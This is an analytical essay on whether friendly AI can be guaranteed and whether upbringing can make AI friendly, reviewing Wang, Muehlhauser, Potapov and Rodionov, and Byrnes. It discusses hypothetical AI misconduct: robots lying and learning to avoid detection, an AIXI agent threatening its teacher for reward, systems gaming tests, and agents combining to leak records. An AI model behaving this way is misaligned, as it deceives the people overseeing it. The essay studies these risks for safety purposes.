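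These models learned a serviceable concept of harm from text, without anyone writing a definition for them, so the older claim that machines could hardly learn such concepts now looks too strong. An AI may not need concepts that match ours everywhere to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motivations need not be especially human-like, provided it behaves safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. A hospital assistant with an odd view of molecular smiley faces could still be safe on the ward. But its designers would need to know which dangerous situations it will meet and whether its concept of harm will still be sound in them, and both are harder to predict if the assistant keeps learning.

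## The argument against guarantees, premise by premise

Wang made his case against guaranteed friendliness in pieces, first in his letters to Muehlhauser in April 2012 and then in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, his conference paper of that December. Put together, the pieces give an argument with five premises:

1. Any general intelligence works with insufficient knowledge and resources.
2. The goals it actively pursues, and the concepts it applies them with, therefore depend on its experience.
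3. No designer fully controls that experience.
4. Even with good goals, it can do harm through ignorance.
5. Humans do not agree on what its goals should be.

Wang concludes that no design can guarantee a friendly AI.

### Which premises support which conclusion

Ignorance alone is enough to defeat a guarantee that an AI will never hurt anyone. Suppose a hospital assistant has good goals that can never change. One decision in 10,000 involves a situation unlike any it knows about, and it misjudges one in ten of these in a way that harms somebody. It therefore does harm in at least one decision in 100,000, and better goals would not lower that figure. More knowledge would lower it, but only knowing everything relevant would bring it to zero.

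A guarantee about what the AI tries to do is harder to argue against. Let D be the system's design, including its original goals, let E be everything it experiences, and let g(D, E) be the goals it ends up pursuing. Developers can guarantee good intentions if g(D, E) is good for every E that might occur. They could either find a design whose goals stay good whatever happens to it, or prevent the experiences that would spoil its goals. Wang argues that the first is impossible because goals depend on experience, and the second because nobody fully controls experience. He needs both claims, because either method would be enough.

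| What developers might promise | Why Wang thinks they can't | What would answer him |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will come to harm through the AI | It can do harm through ignorance | An AI that always knows enough about the consequences |
| The AI will always try to do good | Its goals depend on experience that designers do not fully control | Goals that stay good under any experience, or full control of the experience |
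| The AI will try to do what humanity wants | Humans disagree about what they want | A promise limited to what people agree on |

Wang's condition of insufficient knowledge and resources explains why an AI would be ignorant and why it would have to derive new goals. The point about ignorance depends on only a small part of that condition, since even AIXI, with unlimited computing power, could do damage while learning about its surroundings.

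### Limited knowledge and resources

Muehlhauser objected that a broader definition of intelligence leaves the danger in place. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue in *Intelligence Explosion* that an uncontrolled explosion of machine intelligence could destroy everything people value, whether or not the machines meet Wang's condition. Wang had written that AGI in Muehlhauser and Salamon's sense would never be built. Muehlhauser asked whether he meant that, since such an AGI would only have to be at least as good as humans at achieving goals in nearly every field. He also asked whether Wang thought humans were close to a natural ceiling. Wang did not address that question in his next letter.

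Muehlhauser also referred Wang to Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) for the argument that instrumental convergence holds under Wang's condition too. Wang answered in his conference paper that a superintelligence would still lack knowledge and resources, and so could not achieve all its goals. That is true, but a system that fails at most of what it tries may still do serious harm when it succeeds.

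So Muehlhauser is right about the danger, but whether an AI is dangerous is a separate question from whether anyone can guarantee its friendliness. His broad definition helps him there too, because it includes systems for which a guarantee might be easier to give. Developers could train a system and then permanently stop its learning, so that its goals could no longer drift. Wang would call the result an ordinary computer, but that label would matter little to its owners if it could diagnose illnesses and design bridges.

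Many current AI agents are partly like this. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) describe such an agent as a fixed language model that can write and run programs on a general computing device. They show that no algorithm can predict, for every such agent, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. A blacklist can contain the text of a program that erases a hospital's records, but endless other programs would do the same thing.

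If the agent's context and running time have fixed limits, the question becomes answerable in principle. Franco and Gershenson show that it is still PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. All known methods for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Stopping a model's learning therefore does not restore a general guarantee. As with Rice's theorem, though, designers can choose an easier case. If an agent can only pick one of five fixed commands, it no longer has a general computing device, and designers can check all five.

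### Goals that depend on experience

In a system like NARS, a derived goal can persist after it stops serving its purpose, and even a goal with fixed wording can change in meaning as the system's concepts change. Wang infers that a system's derived goals may conflict with the goals its designers gave it. One reader of the LessWrong extract from his paper found this argument weak and asked whether Wang was claiming that every practical method of deriving goals must produce inconsistencies, or that inconsistencies are desirable.

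Wang concludes only that there is "no guarantee" of consistency except in highly simplified situations. That is enough to deny that designers can be certain, but he also has to show that some possible experience would make the goals unfriendly, not just different. An assistant that starts to value punctuality, for example, has changed its goals without becoming dangerous.

Wang told Muehlhauser that the same design and initial goals can lead to "very different goals" after different experiences. This is plausible for NARS, which can derive almost any goal if it has the right beliefs, but it is less clearly true of every design. Designers might build a system that learns freely about medicine but has a few goals that learning cannot change. Wang would have to show either that these goals would fail anyway or that the system would be useless. He has good reasons for doubt, since such goals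 would still depend on concepts that change, but he argues mainly from his own design and from human psychology. His premise is therefore well supported for systems that learn without restriction but unproved for others.

### Control over experience

Wang expects that controlling an AI's experience will "probably be the main approach" to making it safe, but he denies that the control could be complete. *A General Theory of Intelligence* adds that if people could fully control a system's experience, they could fully predict its behaviour, but then it could not be fully intelligent.

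Developers have more control than this may suggest, because they choose the training data and can test a copy before releasing the original. A comment on a draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* describes how an AI could save occasional snapshots of itself and record its inputs, which would let it reconstruct any past state exactly. Developers could use the same method. If an assistant became rude in March, they could load the February version, replay the recorded conversations to find the one after which its manner changed, and restore the version from just before that conversation.

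Tests of a learning program would have to cover too many possible experiences. For example, a dosing program might read a form with five boxes, each with ten possible entries, which allows 10⁵, or 100,000, possible forms. If the program never changes, its developers can test its answer to every form in a tenth of a second, at a million tests per second. If the program learns from each patient, its answer depends on all the forms it has seen and their order. For its third patient, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences of forms, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 32 years. For the fourth patient, it would take more than three million years.

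An AI that talks to the public can receive far more inputs than a form allows, and some people will choose theirs to corrupt it. It also influences its own experience, because a system that has come to prefer flattering questions may steer conversations towards them and then learn from the result. Even the training data give developers less control than they seem to, because no one can read trillions of words, and developers who knew every word would still not know what the system had learned from them.

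An AI's experience also includes other AI systems. Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely in a group. For example, one hospital agent might read patients' records but send messages only to other agents in the building, while another writes to people outside but never sees a record. Neither can leak a diagnosis alone, but if the first mentions one to the second, the second can pass it on.

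Restoring an earlier version doesn't undo the harm the later one did. Somebody also has to notice the problem, and the earlier version will go wrong in the same way if it has the same experience. Wang is therefore right that control is incomplete for any AI that deals freely with the world. His claim doesn't hold for a program with few possible inputs and no further learning, though he would not call such a program intelligent.

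### Harm through ignorance

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, complains that writers on AI safety often fail to distinguish an agent's intentions from its actions, and its actions from their consequences. People care most about the consequences, which neither the agent nor its makers can predict accurately.

Proofs about agents can suffer from the same confusion. Yampolskiy quotes the criticism that such proofs tend to deal with layered systems, covering the layer that decides and leaving perception and movement to parts that nobody can inspect. Suppose developers prove that a planning program will never choose penicillin for a patient listed as allergic to it, and a neural network reads the doctor's handwritten allergy list. If the network misreads "penicillin" as some other word, the planner may choose penicillin without violating the proof, and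 the patient may die.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the conditions that must hold for an AI agent's plausible choice to lead to a safe result. When a nurse asks an agent to cancel Mr Brown's scan, the agent has to find the right Mr Brown, and the nurse must have the authority to cancel. Cancelling must be permitted at that moment, and the booking system must respond as the agent expects. Somebody must notice if the cancellation also removed an operation that depended on the scan, and there must be a way to restore it. If each condition held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 94% of the time. Good intentions don't guarantee any of these conditions, although checks can make several of them more reliable. But a program can check whether a database entry has changed much more easily than whether somebody was treated fairly.

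Wang also objects to Yudkowsky's hope for an AI whose goals stay "knowably stable" while it rewrites itself, arguing that a system with limited resources cannot accurately know the consequences of its actions. This objection applies to goals because rewriting oneself is an action, and one of its consequences may be a change of goals. An AI that misunderstood its own code could remove its concern for patients while trying to make itself faster. Yudkowsky's proposed remedy, a proof before each change, would help if the goal were a definite piece of code, but would help less if it depended on millions of learned connections that also served other purposes.

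### Disagreement about goals

In his letters, Wang asked where the specification of an AI's goals would come from, because humans are "not well known for reaching consensus on almost anything". He was answering *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, in which Muehlhauser recommends the approach behind coherent extrapolated volition. That approach might remove disagreements that come from ignorance, but two people who knew all the facts about abortion could still disagree about it.

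Developers may not need that much agreement, because they can limit a promise to what people agree on, as with the three siblings who disagreed about their mother's care. Hardly anyone would want a hospital's AI assistant to seize control of the hospital. A promise that it will not do so covers much of what people fear from AI without settling any disputed moral question.

The assistant cannot always avoid taking a side. If two patients need the last bed in intensive care, and one is younger while the other is more likely to survive, giving the bed to either takes a side in a dispute over who should have priority, and leaving it empty would be worse for both. The assistant could hand the decision to a committee, since people often accept a procedure even when they dislike its result, as most voters do when their candidate loses. An AI that served all of humanity would have no such committee,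 or at least none that everyone recognised.

Disagreement therefore limits what developers can promise, but not how certain they can be of keeping the promise. An AI could follow a disputed rule with perfect reliability, and people who rejected the rule would still deny that the AI was friendly.

### The comparison with parents

Wang told Muehlhauser that nobody can design a safe AI, just as nobody can require parents to have only "safe" babies who will never become criminals. One reader of Muehlhauser and Wang (2012) thought it would take a tremendous amount of evidence to show that making a new AGI safe is anything like raising a child. Another answered that an AGI modelled directly on the brain would obviously start like a child. Wang expects that an AGI could have a very different body, different motives and a different history from a human's. His argument requires only that an AGI's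 later conduct is not settled when it is made, so it doesn't depend on either reader being right.

The comparison is fair on that point, but it understates what design can do. Parents do not choose their baby's genes or brain. An engineer with so little control over a bridge's design could not promise much about the bridge either.

Babies are also much less powerful than the machines Muehlhauser had in mind. A society can tolerate not knowing which babies will become criminals because a single criminal usually does limited damage. One reader pointed out that escaped prisoners do not go on to build empires that challenge governments, and another that we do not fear people of exceptional intelligence. But other people of roughly equal strength keep both groups in check, and nobody could do the same to an AI able to overpower everyone.

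The comparison with raising children also fails because AI systems can be copied. Parents have to start again with every child, but *A General Theory of Intelligence* notes that people could load an educated system's memory into another system, which could then skip its education. Developers could raise a hundred systems, test them, copy the best and discard the rest. This would improve the average result if the tests measured the right thing. But if one of the hundred had merely learned to do well on tests, the developers might choose that one and copy it a million times.

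A child also grows up slowly enough for parents to respond to small thefts before there are large ones, but an AI might improve much faster. One of the dialogue's readers suggested calculating the minimum time a program would need to become more capable than its makers, and stopping it sooner. If it needed at least 35 minutes, the makers could safely run it for 30. Another reader replied that learning comes in jumps, and that Michelangelo achieved far more than other people who lived as long. The plan would need a reliable minimum for the fastest possible learner, and neither reader knew how to calculate one.

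Developers can record everything that happens inside a program, whereas parents cannot look inside a child's head. This is an advantage as long as the developers understand what they see. The same reader who mentioned Michelangelo imagined monkeys who keep a man in a cave and make him produce toys for them. They watch the entrance in case he tries to leave, but when he sits at the back building a machine gun from spare parts, they see him do it and don't recognize the danger.

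### What does not follow

Wang sometimes claims more than his premises support. He writes that a friendly AI will be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design". But if an AI's eventual goals are g(D, E), showing that they depend on E does not show that they depend only a little on D. An acorn needs water to grow, but watering it will never produce a tomato plant. Experiments are needed to find out how much the goals depend on each, and the answer may differ between designs.

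He still considers design important. *A General Theory of Intelligence* warns that education usually cannot make up for an innate defect in a system's intelligence, and tells researchers to make the best choice they can at each stage of design. It also denies that AI must eventually get out of control, because even a goal that has lost its purpose comes from a parent goal and a belief, both of which people can influence.

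Some designs can be riskier than others even if none comes with a guarantee. A system that fails once in a hundred tasks and one that fails once in a hundred million both lack a guarantee. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) think a guarantee is unlikely for any advanced AGI. They reject the view that the only options are therefore to hold back AGI or to plunge recklessly into the unknown, and propose ways to make friendliness more probable.

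High reliability also remains possible, because none of the five premises specifies how likely or how severe the harm would be. "It can do harm through ignorance" is true of an AI that harms someone every day and of one that would do so once in a million years. Wang himself says that people can and should make AI safer. Showing that an AI will be too dangerous to use requires estimates of how often it will fail and how much damage it will do, which can't be derived from this argument.

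### Muehlhauser's appeal to new insight

Muehlhauser conceded to Wang that Friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible", and that it looked impossible at the moment. But he added that problems often look impossible just before a few insights make them clearer, sometimes by showing that people were asking the wrong question. He thought the research was worth doing because it might be the only way to secure a good future.

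That can be a good reason to try, since even a small chance of success may justify the work if success would be valuable enough. But it is not evidence that the chance exists, because impossible problems look impossible too. For two thousand years people looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked ruler, until a proof in 1837 showed that no method works for every angle. Anyone can do it with a ruler that has two marks on it, or get as close as they like without the marks, so people who gave up the original problem could still get nearly everything they had wanted from a solution.

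How much a new insight could achieve depends on which premise it addresses. No discovery about the design of minds could give an AI every fact about every patient, so the argument from ignorance would still hold. Muehlhauser seems to accept this. In a passage quoted in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), he writes that even solving the known problems of Friendly AI would not mean that anyone could build a "provably friendly" AGI in the strongest sense, and that nobody should read such terms as a 100% guarantee.

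A new insight could do more to weaken the claim that experience will change an AI's goals. Wang has not proved that this would happen in every useful design, and somebody may find one that learns about the world without losing its concern for people. That concern would have to survive changes in the AI's concepts that its designers had not foreseen, and neither Wang nor Muehlhauser knew how to build such a system.

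## The claim that friendliness depends on upbringing and company

If nobody knows how to build an AI that is sure to keep caring about people, perhaps people could raise one to care. This idea can mean three things. The influence claim is that an AI's experience affects how friendly it becomes. The main-means claim is that experience is the main way people can make it friendly. The sufficiency claim is that a good upbringing would make it friendly however its builders had designed it.

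Guide dogs illustrate the differences between these claims. Everyone agrees that training affects how well a dog guides a blind person. A trainer might say that training matters more than breeding, and a breeder might disagree. Nobody believes that the same training would enable a cat to guide a blind person.

Almost every writer on the subject accepts that an AI's environment influences how friendly it becomes. Even Yudkowsky, who distrusts comparisons between AIs and children, grants that an AI has to get some information from its environment. Wang holds that upbringing is the main means of making an AI friendly, but he rejects the claim that a good upbringing is enough, because he thinks nobody can fully control what an AI experiences. That claim is common in conversation, when people ask why researchers don't just raise an AI in a loving family, but researchers seldom defend it. Those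 who come closest add that the AI must first have the right nature, such as a wish for company.

### Child machines

In the 1950 paper that introduced his test for machine intelligence, Alan Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of writing one that simulates an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, mostly blank, so that programmers would have little to write. A teacher would use rewards, punishments and plain instructions. Turing wanted a machine that could think, and he did not ask whether it would be kind. But he expected that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it, which still makes it hard to check what an AI has learned.

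AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, starts out knowing almost nothing. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) imagines it controlling a humanoid robot. Its reward depends partly on its battery and the state of its body, and partly on what its teachers give it. Without a teacher, it would run out of power. Hutter expects it to listen to its teachers. He thinks many aspects of its conduct, including whether it would be friendly or psychopathic, probably depend on its upbringing. For instance, if its teachers raised it to believe in a heaven of endless reward, it would probably kill itself to get there.

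Hutter also says that such a robot might threaten the teacher to get more reward. AIXI's upbringing changes its beliefs about how to get reward, but its goal is always reward. The influence claim is therefore true even of an agent whose goal never changes. But such an agent will behave well only while it believes that good behaviour brings reward.

### Wang on education

Wang expects more from education because, in his design, it can change the goals themselves. He defines education as experience that somebody has chosen in advance so that a system ends up with particular goals, beliefs and actions. *A General Theory of Intelligence* distinguishes five stages in the life of a system based on NARS:

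1. The intrinsic core is the reasoning program. Apart from a few settings, it is the same in every such system, and it never changes.
2. The executable operations are the system's senses, limbs and software tools.
3. The initial memory may be empty or may already contain goals and beliefs.
4. During education time, teachers choose the system's materials, or let it deal only with a tutor.
5. During exploration time, the system meets the world without restriction and learns on its own.

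The last two can overlap, as when a student nurse spends mornings in class and afternoons on the ward. Wang thinks a system's intelligence comes from the core, while its goals and beliefs come mainly from experience. Since the core is morally neutral, he concludes that people "have to teach an AI to be human-friendly" and cannot design it to be so.

Such a system connects what it is taught with everything else it believes and derives further goals from it. A hospital assistant told always to be honest with patients, for example, might conclude that it should read every patient the full list of ways an operation can go wrong. A teacher therefore needs a plan and a good understanding of how the system usually processes what it is told. Wang also warns that education often spreads a society's biases along with its knowledge.

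Wang's contrast between teaching and designing depends partly on what he counts as teaching. He would load the initial memory with goals in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the science-fiction rules that forbid robots to harm people. He counts this as a kind of experience, because the same memory could have come from an earlier education. Most people would call it design when programmers write goals into a machine before it starts running. The real disagreement is over whether those goals last, since Wang thinks that later experience can revise anything in the memory.

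Design matters even with a neutral core. NARS adopts the goals its tutor states because its designers gave it a way to receive goals. Without further safeguards, it would accept a stranger's goals just as easily.

### An infant agent among adults

Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an "infant" agent that learns its values from "mature" agents around it, who may be humans. They worry that an agent built to maximise reward will take control of the reward, for example by forcing people to deliver it. So they want to use rewards only at first, to teach the agent which states of the world are good. Later it should pursue those states and largely ignore new rewards. They compare this to parents who appeal to what a child already cares about.

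They tested a simple version in a small simulated world with one dangerous state. The agent's "somatic" rewards, which correspond to bodily pleasure and pain, gave no sign of the danger. For a time the agent also received "social" rewards that did. At the end of this period it stored a value Q′ for each action in each situation, which was its estimate of the total reward that would follow. Potapov and Rodionov then stopped the social rewards and changed the somatic ones at random. From then on the agent learned as if each action brought a reward of

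r + (1 − γ)γₘQ′

Here r is the new somatic reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a reward one step later relative to one now. The factor γₘ sets how heavily the agent weighs its upbringing. Multiplying by 1 − γ converts a long-run total into an amount per step, because a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ).

In an invented example, a kitchen robot repeatedly chooses whether to carry hot soup around a playing child or straight past her. Going around brings a somatic reward of 1 and the shortcut brings 2, but during the robot's upbringing the shortcut also brings a social reward of −4. With γ = 0.5, the robot learns and stores Q′ = 2 for going around and Q′ = −1 for the shortcut, so it goes around.

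The social rewards then stop, and the somatic reward for the shortcut rises to 3. If γₘ is 1, going around is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and the shortcut is worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the robot walks past the child. If γₘ is 2, going around is worth 3 and the shortcut is worth 2, so the robot goes around, and its upbringing still affects its behaviour after the social rewards have stopped. A large enough somatic reward can outweigh this effect. If the reward for the shortcut rises to 5, the shortcut is worth 4 and the robot takes it even when γₘ is 2.

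Potapov and Rodionov conclude from their experiments that the approach is feasible. They rely on the same process that worried Wang, in which a value survives after its original reason has gone, but here that process protects the child. The agent also stores its old somatic rewards along with the social ones, so it keeps valuing things that are outdated.

Their larger proposal is an agent that infers other agents' values and adopts them. It would describe the world as containing other agents with their own histories and aims, which usually makes descriptions of a world with people in it shorter and more accurate. They call a built-in preference for such descriptions an "ethical bias". Ordinary AIXI could also infer what people want, but it would use that knowledge only to get more reward, so the designers have to make the agent adopt the values it infers.

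Potapov and Rodionov assume that the adults have perfect values. In a family of swindlers, the infant would learn to swindle, and in most families it would have to choose between people who disagree. They recognise that the agent may not infer other agents' values reliably, and they offer no proof of safety. But they reasonably argue that an infant agent cannot plan to seize power until it understands the world well enough to form such a plan, so its values could mature along with its abilities.

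### Giving the machine a social nature

Jilk and colleagues (2017) considered AI that imitates the essential computations of the human brain. They argue that it is appropriate and even crucial to reason about this kind of AI as if it were a person, though doing so is usually a mistake with other designs. Their proposal begins with basic drives, which operate before a child has concepts or language. For example, a newborn looks towards faces and cries for company before it knows what a mother is. They think such drives may be essential to intellectual development, since a child who wants company has a reason to learn to talk. The same drives could help people steer the AI towards friendliness. Jilk and colleagues would build in these drives first and then raise the AI in a loving human family.

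*Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself* likewise recommends building an AI that works like a brain at every level and raising it much as people raise a child. Its main reason is that no reward formula could capture human interests, so an AI that learned from one would probably end up misaligned. But programmers who want to give an AI a drive for company must also specify what triggers it. They have to hope that a drive is easier to specify than everything it will eventually lead a well-raised adult to value.

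One good habit may support another, though the evidence is limited. *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* proposes that robots acquire different kinds of helpful behaviour in stages. In a simulation, the expectations an agent formed in one kind of helpful behaviour carried over to a second. This is encouraging for the idea of a gradual upbringing, but a simulation of two behaviours doesn't show that a whole character can be formed this way.

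*Robot Ethics*, by Blake, Stahl and Fairweather, makes a more philosophical argument for a human-like nature. The view is probably Blake's, since the abstract uses "I" and refers to an earlier argument that apparently comes from a 2007 paper by him alone. On this view, a being's values come from its nature, so what is good for a robot with an alien nature need not be good for us. If builders give such a robot sympathy for humanity and it can rewrite itself, it may change some of its goals to achieve others, and it is likely to drop those that don't fit its nature first. Builders should therefore create a social being with a nature like ours, and people should treat it as an equal. It should then have no more trouble being good than we do.

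The argument depends on a difference between a robot's nature and what its builders put into it. In a person, we might contrast an inborn liking for sweet food with a diet that a doctor orders. But builders choose everything in a robot's first program, including whatever Blake and colleagues would call its nature. Their point makes more sense if it is about how well a robot's drives fit together. If a robot has a hundred drives that favour competition and one rule that favours sympathy, the rule obstructs nearly all of those drives, so the robot has many reasons to weaken it. The robot has fewer reasons to do so if sympathy supports its other drives.

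This does not mean that the robot has to resemble us. A machine with a few simple drives might have less internal conflict than a human, whose kindness coexists with envy and vengefulness. This agrees with the earlier point from *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that safe motivations need not be especially human-like. Blake and colleagues also admit that a human-like nature guarantees nothing, and say that "we shouldn't expect more of ourselves than we do of God".

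### Why a loving family is not enough

The main reply to the sufficiency claim comes from Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AGI safe. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how he divides the brain into two interacting subsystems. The learning subsystem starts out knowing nothing, learns throughout life, and can learn almost anything. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals, priorities and reward signals that determine what the learning subsystem has to learn.

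Upbringing therefore depends on the drives a child is born with. A father's smile at his daughter's drawing encourages her because her brain already treats a smile as a reward. People have occasionally raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with all the affection they would give a child, and Byrnes notes that such stories often end in terrible injuries. These animals can learn, but their drives differ from a child's.

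Yudkowsky argued that growing kind in response to kindness is a complicated ability, which humans owe to millions of years of evolution in groups. An AI would lack it unless its builders put it there or training produced it. A machine that wanted only paperclips would still want only paperclips if loving parents raised it. He added that programmers who could make an AI kind when treated kindly would find it easier to make it kind unconditionally. If so, they have little reason to copy human childhood, with its rebellions and grudges.

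This last step is less convincing than the rest. To code unconditional kindness directly, programmers would have to specify what kindness requires in every kind of situation. A drive to feel good when nearby people are pleased might take far less code, because experience would supply the detail. Nobody yet knows whether brains have such short cuts, and much of Byrnes's research is an attempt to find out.

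The learner must also understand what its family is trying to teach. Ben Goertzel has proposed building a mind with friendly goals and a roughly human-like structure, then raising it with care and bringing it into society. Sotala replies in the draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* that such a mind would still very probably turn out unfriendly. Without human ways of generalising, it would probably mislearn its family's concepts, and the family could not look inside it to check. Language models did learn a usable concept of harm, but from an enormous amount of text. A mind taught by a few people in one household would have far less to learn from.

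### Two learners and a lie

A thought experiment shows what the drives contribute. Two household robots, one social and one solitary, have the same bodies, learning program and family, and both get reward for finishing jobs. The designers have given only the social robot two more sources of reward. It gains reward when people seem pleased with it and loses reward when they seem displeased, and it shares a little in the pleasure and distress of those around it.

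Each robot breaks a vase and tells the mother of the family that the cat did it, so she shuts the cat out in the rain. When she discovers the truth, she is upset. She scolds the robot and takes away its tools for the afternoon.

For the solitary robot, a frown and a raised voice have no value in themselves. It loses reward only when it loses its tools, because it cannot work without them. Suppose a lie saves it the equivalent of one job by sparing it an interruption, and losing the tools means losing five jobs. The robot then learns to lie whenever the chance of discovery is below one in five. If the mother patiently explains how she found out, the robot learns how to lie better next time. If she scolds it but leaves it the tools, it learns only that discovered lies lead to loud noises, which do not affect its reward.

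The social robot starts losing reward as soon as the mother frowns, and it loses more because she and the cat are miserable. After several such episodes, the prospect of lying becomes unpleasant in itself, just as a bell becomes rewarding when food follows it. Once lying is as unpleasant as two jobs, a lie that saves one job is not worth telling, even if nobody could ever find out.

But the social robot might instead learn to avoid being caught, because it told the lie in the morning and the mother became angry only when she discovered it. Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because people react immediately to how someone seems. The family can make the robot more likely to learn honesty by thanking it when it owns up, even when the news is bad.

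If the same robots grew up with people who laugh at a clever lie and admire the liar, the social robot would learn to be proud of lying, while the solitary robot would learn only that lying carries no penalty in that household. Social drives make an AI's company matter more, for good and for ill, so builders who succeed in giving an AI such drives will have the most reason to worry about whom it meets.

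A defender of the sufficiency claim could answer that the solitary robot might also come to value approval. Smiles usually mean that it keeps its tools, so they might become rewards in their own right, as money does for people. But this happens only in some designs, so the result again depends partly on the design. Other learners would gradually stop valuing smiles once people no longer controlled the tools.

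### Built-in instincts or controlled goals

Byrnes sees two broad routes to a brain-like AGI with good aims. With a controlled AGI, designers choose its goal, such as inventing a better solar cell without causing a disaster, and build it to pursue exactly that. With a social-instinct AGI, they work out the inborn drives behind human sympathy and morality and build in all but the worst. They might not know the AGI's particular goals, but they would trust the process that produced them.

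The two routes can be combined. Designers could give an AI human-like sympathy and still inspect its goals, or assign it a fixed task and add sympathy to protect against wild mistakes. Byrnes has been somewhat more hopeful about the social route, because humans show that social instincts can produce decent behaviour, while nothing in nature shows that a controlled AGI is possible.

That comparison is limited because the AI will not resemble humans in every respect, so we can't assume it will turn out as people do. It will probably have no human childhood, its builders may understand only part of the relevant circuitry, and it may think much faster than we do. Designers therefore need to understand in detail how drives and experience combine to produce moral attitudes, and Byrnes says nobody has yet written the textbook on this.

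In his recent *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he tries to supply some of it by describing an inborn signal he calls "Approval Reward". If you and Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other, her good mood makes you feel good and her bad mood makes you feel bad, so you want her to like you and what you do. He distinguishes this from "Sympathy Reward", which makes other people's happiness pleasant whether or not they are thinking about you.

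In notes published in July 2026, Byrnes asks what would happen if designers put both sympathy and Approval Reward into a powerful AGI. Sympathy alone could produce an AI that forces heroin on people, as in the earlier example. Approval Reward could counteract this, because people who want approval learn to respect others' wishes and eventually take pride in being the sort of person who does. He would leave out the drives behind spite and picking fights, though he acknowledges that removing an emotion entirely might make it harder for an AI to empathise with people who have it.

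A sympathetic AI also has to direct its sympathy at the right things. People seem to recognise other people by inborn responses to faces, voices and ways of moving, and to extend their concern to some animals but not others. An AI that recognises too few things as deserving sympathy may care as little about humans as humans do about bacteria, while one that recognises too many may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

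Byrnes also considers what an approval-seeking AI will take pride in, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob might take up wine because his friends admire people who know about it. Or he might love wine first, come to admire others who love it, and then take pride in being like them. Byrnes trusts the first route less, because an AI that wants a particular person's approval may lie to get it. He prefers to start from a dislike of being confused, which he thinks can grow into pride in being honest and clear with others. He partly explains his own honesty this way. He admits that the plan looks convoluted and expects it to fail, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

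He also worries that an AI with both drives would respect social norms while gradually changing them until they permitted what sympathy alone would have chosen. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* concedes a similar problem, that an AI with long-term aims and principles may look for the nearest plan its principles allow. Byrnes's partial answer is that an AI able to plan such a gradual change could also notice what it was doing and disapprove. To disapprove, it would have to care about where its conduct was leading as well as about each step.

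### After the childhood ends

Wang's exploration time raises a separate doubt about upbringing. Parents often shape how a child behaves at home, but twenty years later the child may live in another city and have quite different opinions. Byrnes suggests, as a first approximation, that people who build a brain-like AGI should mostly ignore its childhood. If it keeps learning, it will settle into habits that suit its drives and its environment, whatever its first teachers wanted.

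He then qualifies this, noting that people from very different cultures do end up with different ideas of a good life, and that children who suffer severe neglect can carry the effects for life. An AI may also act before later experience can correct it. If it can rewrite itself, it might make permanent the wishes it formed in its first month. A good childhood is therefore most valuable if the AI will soon do something irreversible. In other cases the company it keeps later may matter more, and Wang agrees that education is never a single event.

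Raising an AI like a child could also be slow. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like AGI might run 1,000 times faster than a brain, so it could gain 20 years of experience in about a week. If its training also required 5,000 hours of conversation with people at human speed, those conversations alone would take about seven months. Several copies could talk to different people at once and combine what they had learned, but a team that skipped the conversations would still have an advantage.

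Byrnes thinks that a loving family would probably work for an AI that already had the right drives, but he doubts that one is necessary. The AI might learn mostly by watching people, for example in videos played at high speed, and designers could mark which people it should admire. However, the social robot learned from the scolding because the mother was displeased with it, and an AI cannot get that experience by only watching others.

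### An agent without equals

Even an excellent upbringing may not prepare an AI for great power. People behave well partly because others of similar strength can check them, and a child learns to share among playmates who can refuse to play. If an AI becomes so powerful that nobody can refuse it anything, it will face a situation its upbringing never included.

In the thought experiment, the solitary robot lies when the chance of discovery is below one in five. A far more intelligent robot could often bring that chance close to zero, and if nobody could take away its tools, it would lose nothing by being discovered. The social robot dislikes lying in itself, which seems safer, but it learned this dislike from the displeasure that followed its lies. If it told many lies that nobody discovered, the same learning process could gradually remove the dislike. The social robot might also rewire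 people's brains to win their approval, as Yudkowsky feared.

One of Jilk's co-authors on the 2017 paper defends cautious comparisons between AI and people in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, but no longer thinks that making an AI human-like is enough to make it friendly. Human drives are hard to copy, and humans themselves behave well only within particular societies. Slavery and genocide needed the cooperation of many people with normal sympathies, some of whom went along because resisting would have endangered their families. Peers can corrupt us as well as restrain us, so living among equals does not fully protect against bad behavior either.

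Byrnes presents the debate about power as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist holds that honesty depends on a small fear of getting caught, which would vanish once getting caught became impossible. The optimist replies that people can care how they would look to someone who has no power over them. For example, a Christian may ask what Jesus would think of her, and others try to live up to a cartoon character. Byrnes himself hates the idea of being caught in a lie, even by people who wouldn't mind, but he is willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them openly. He concludes that he cares about being honest, and that the fear of getting caught is a minor part of it.

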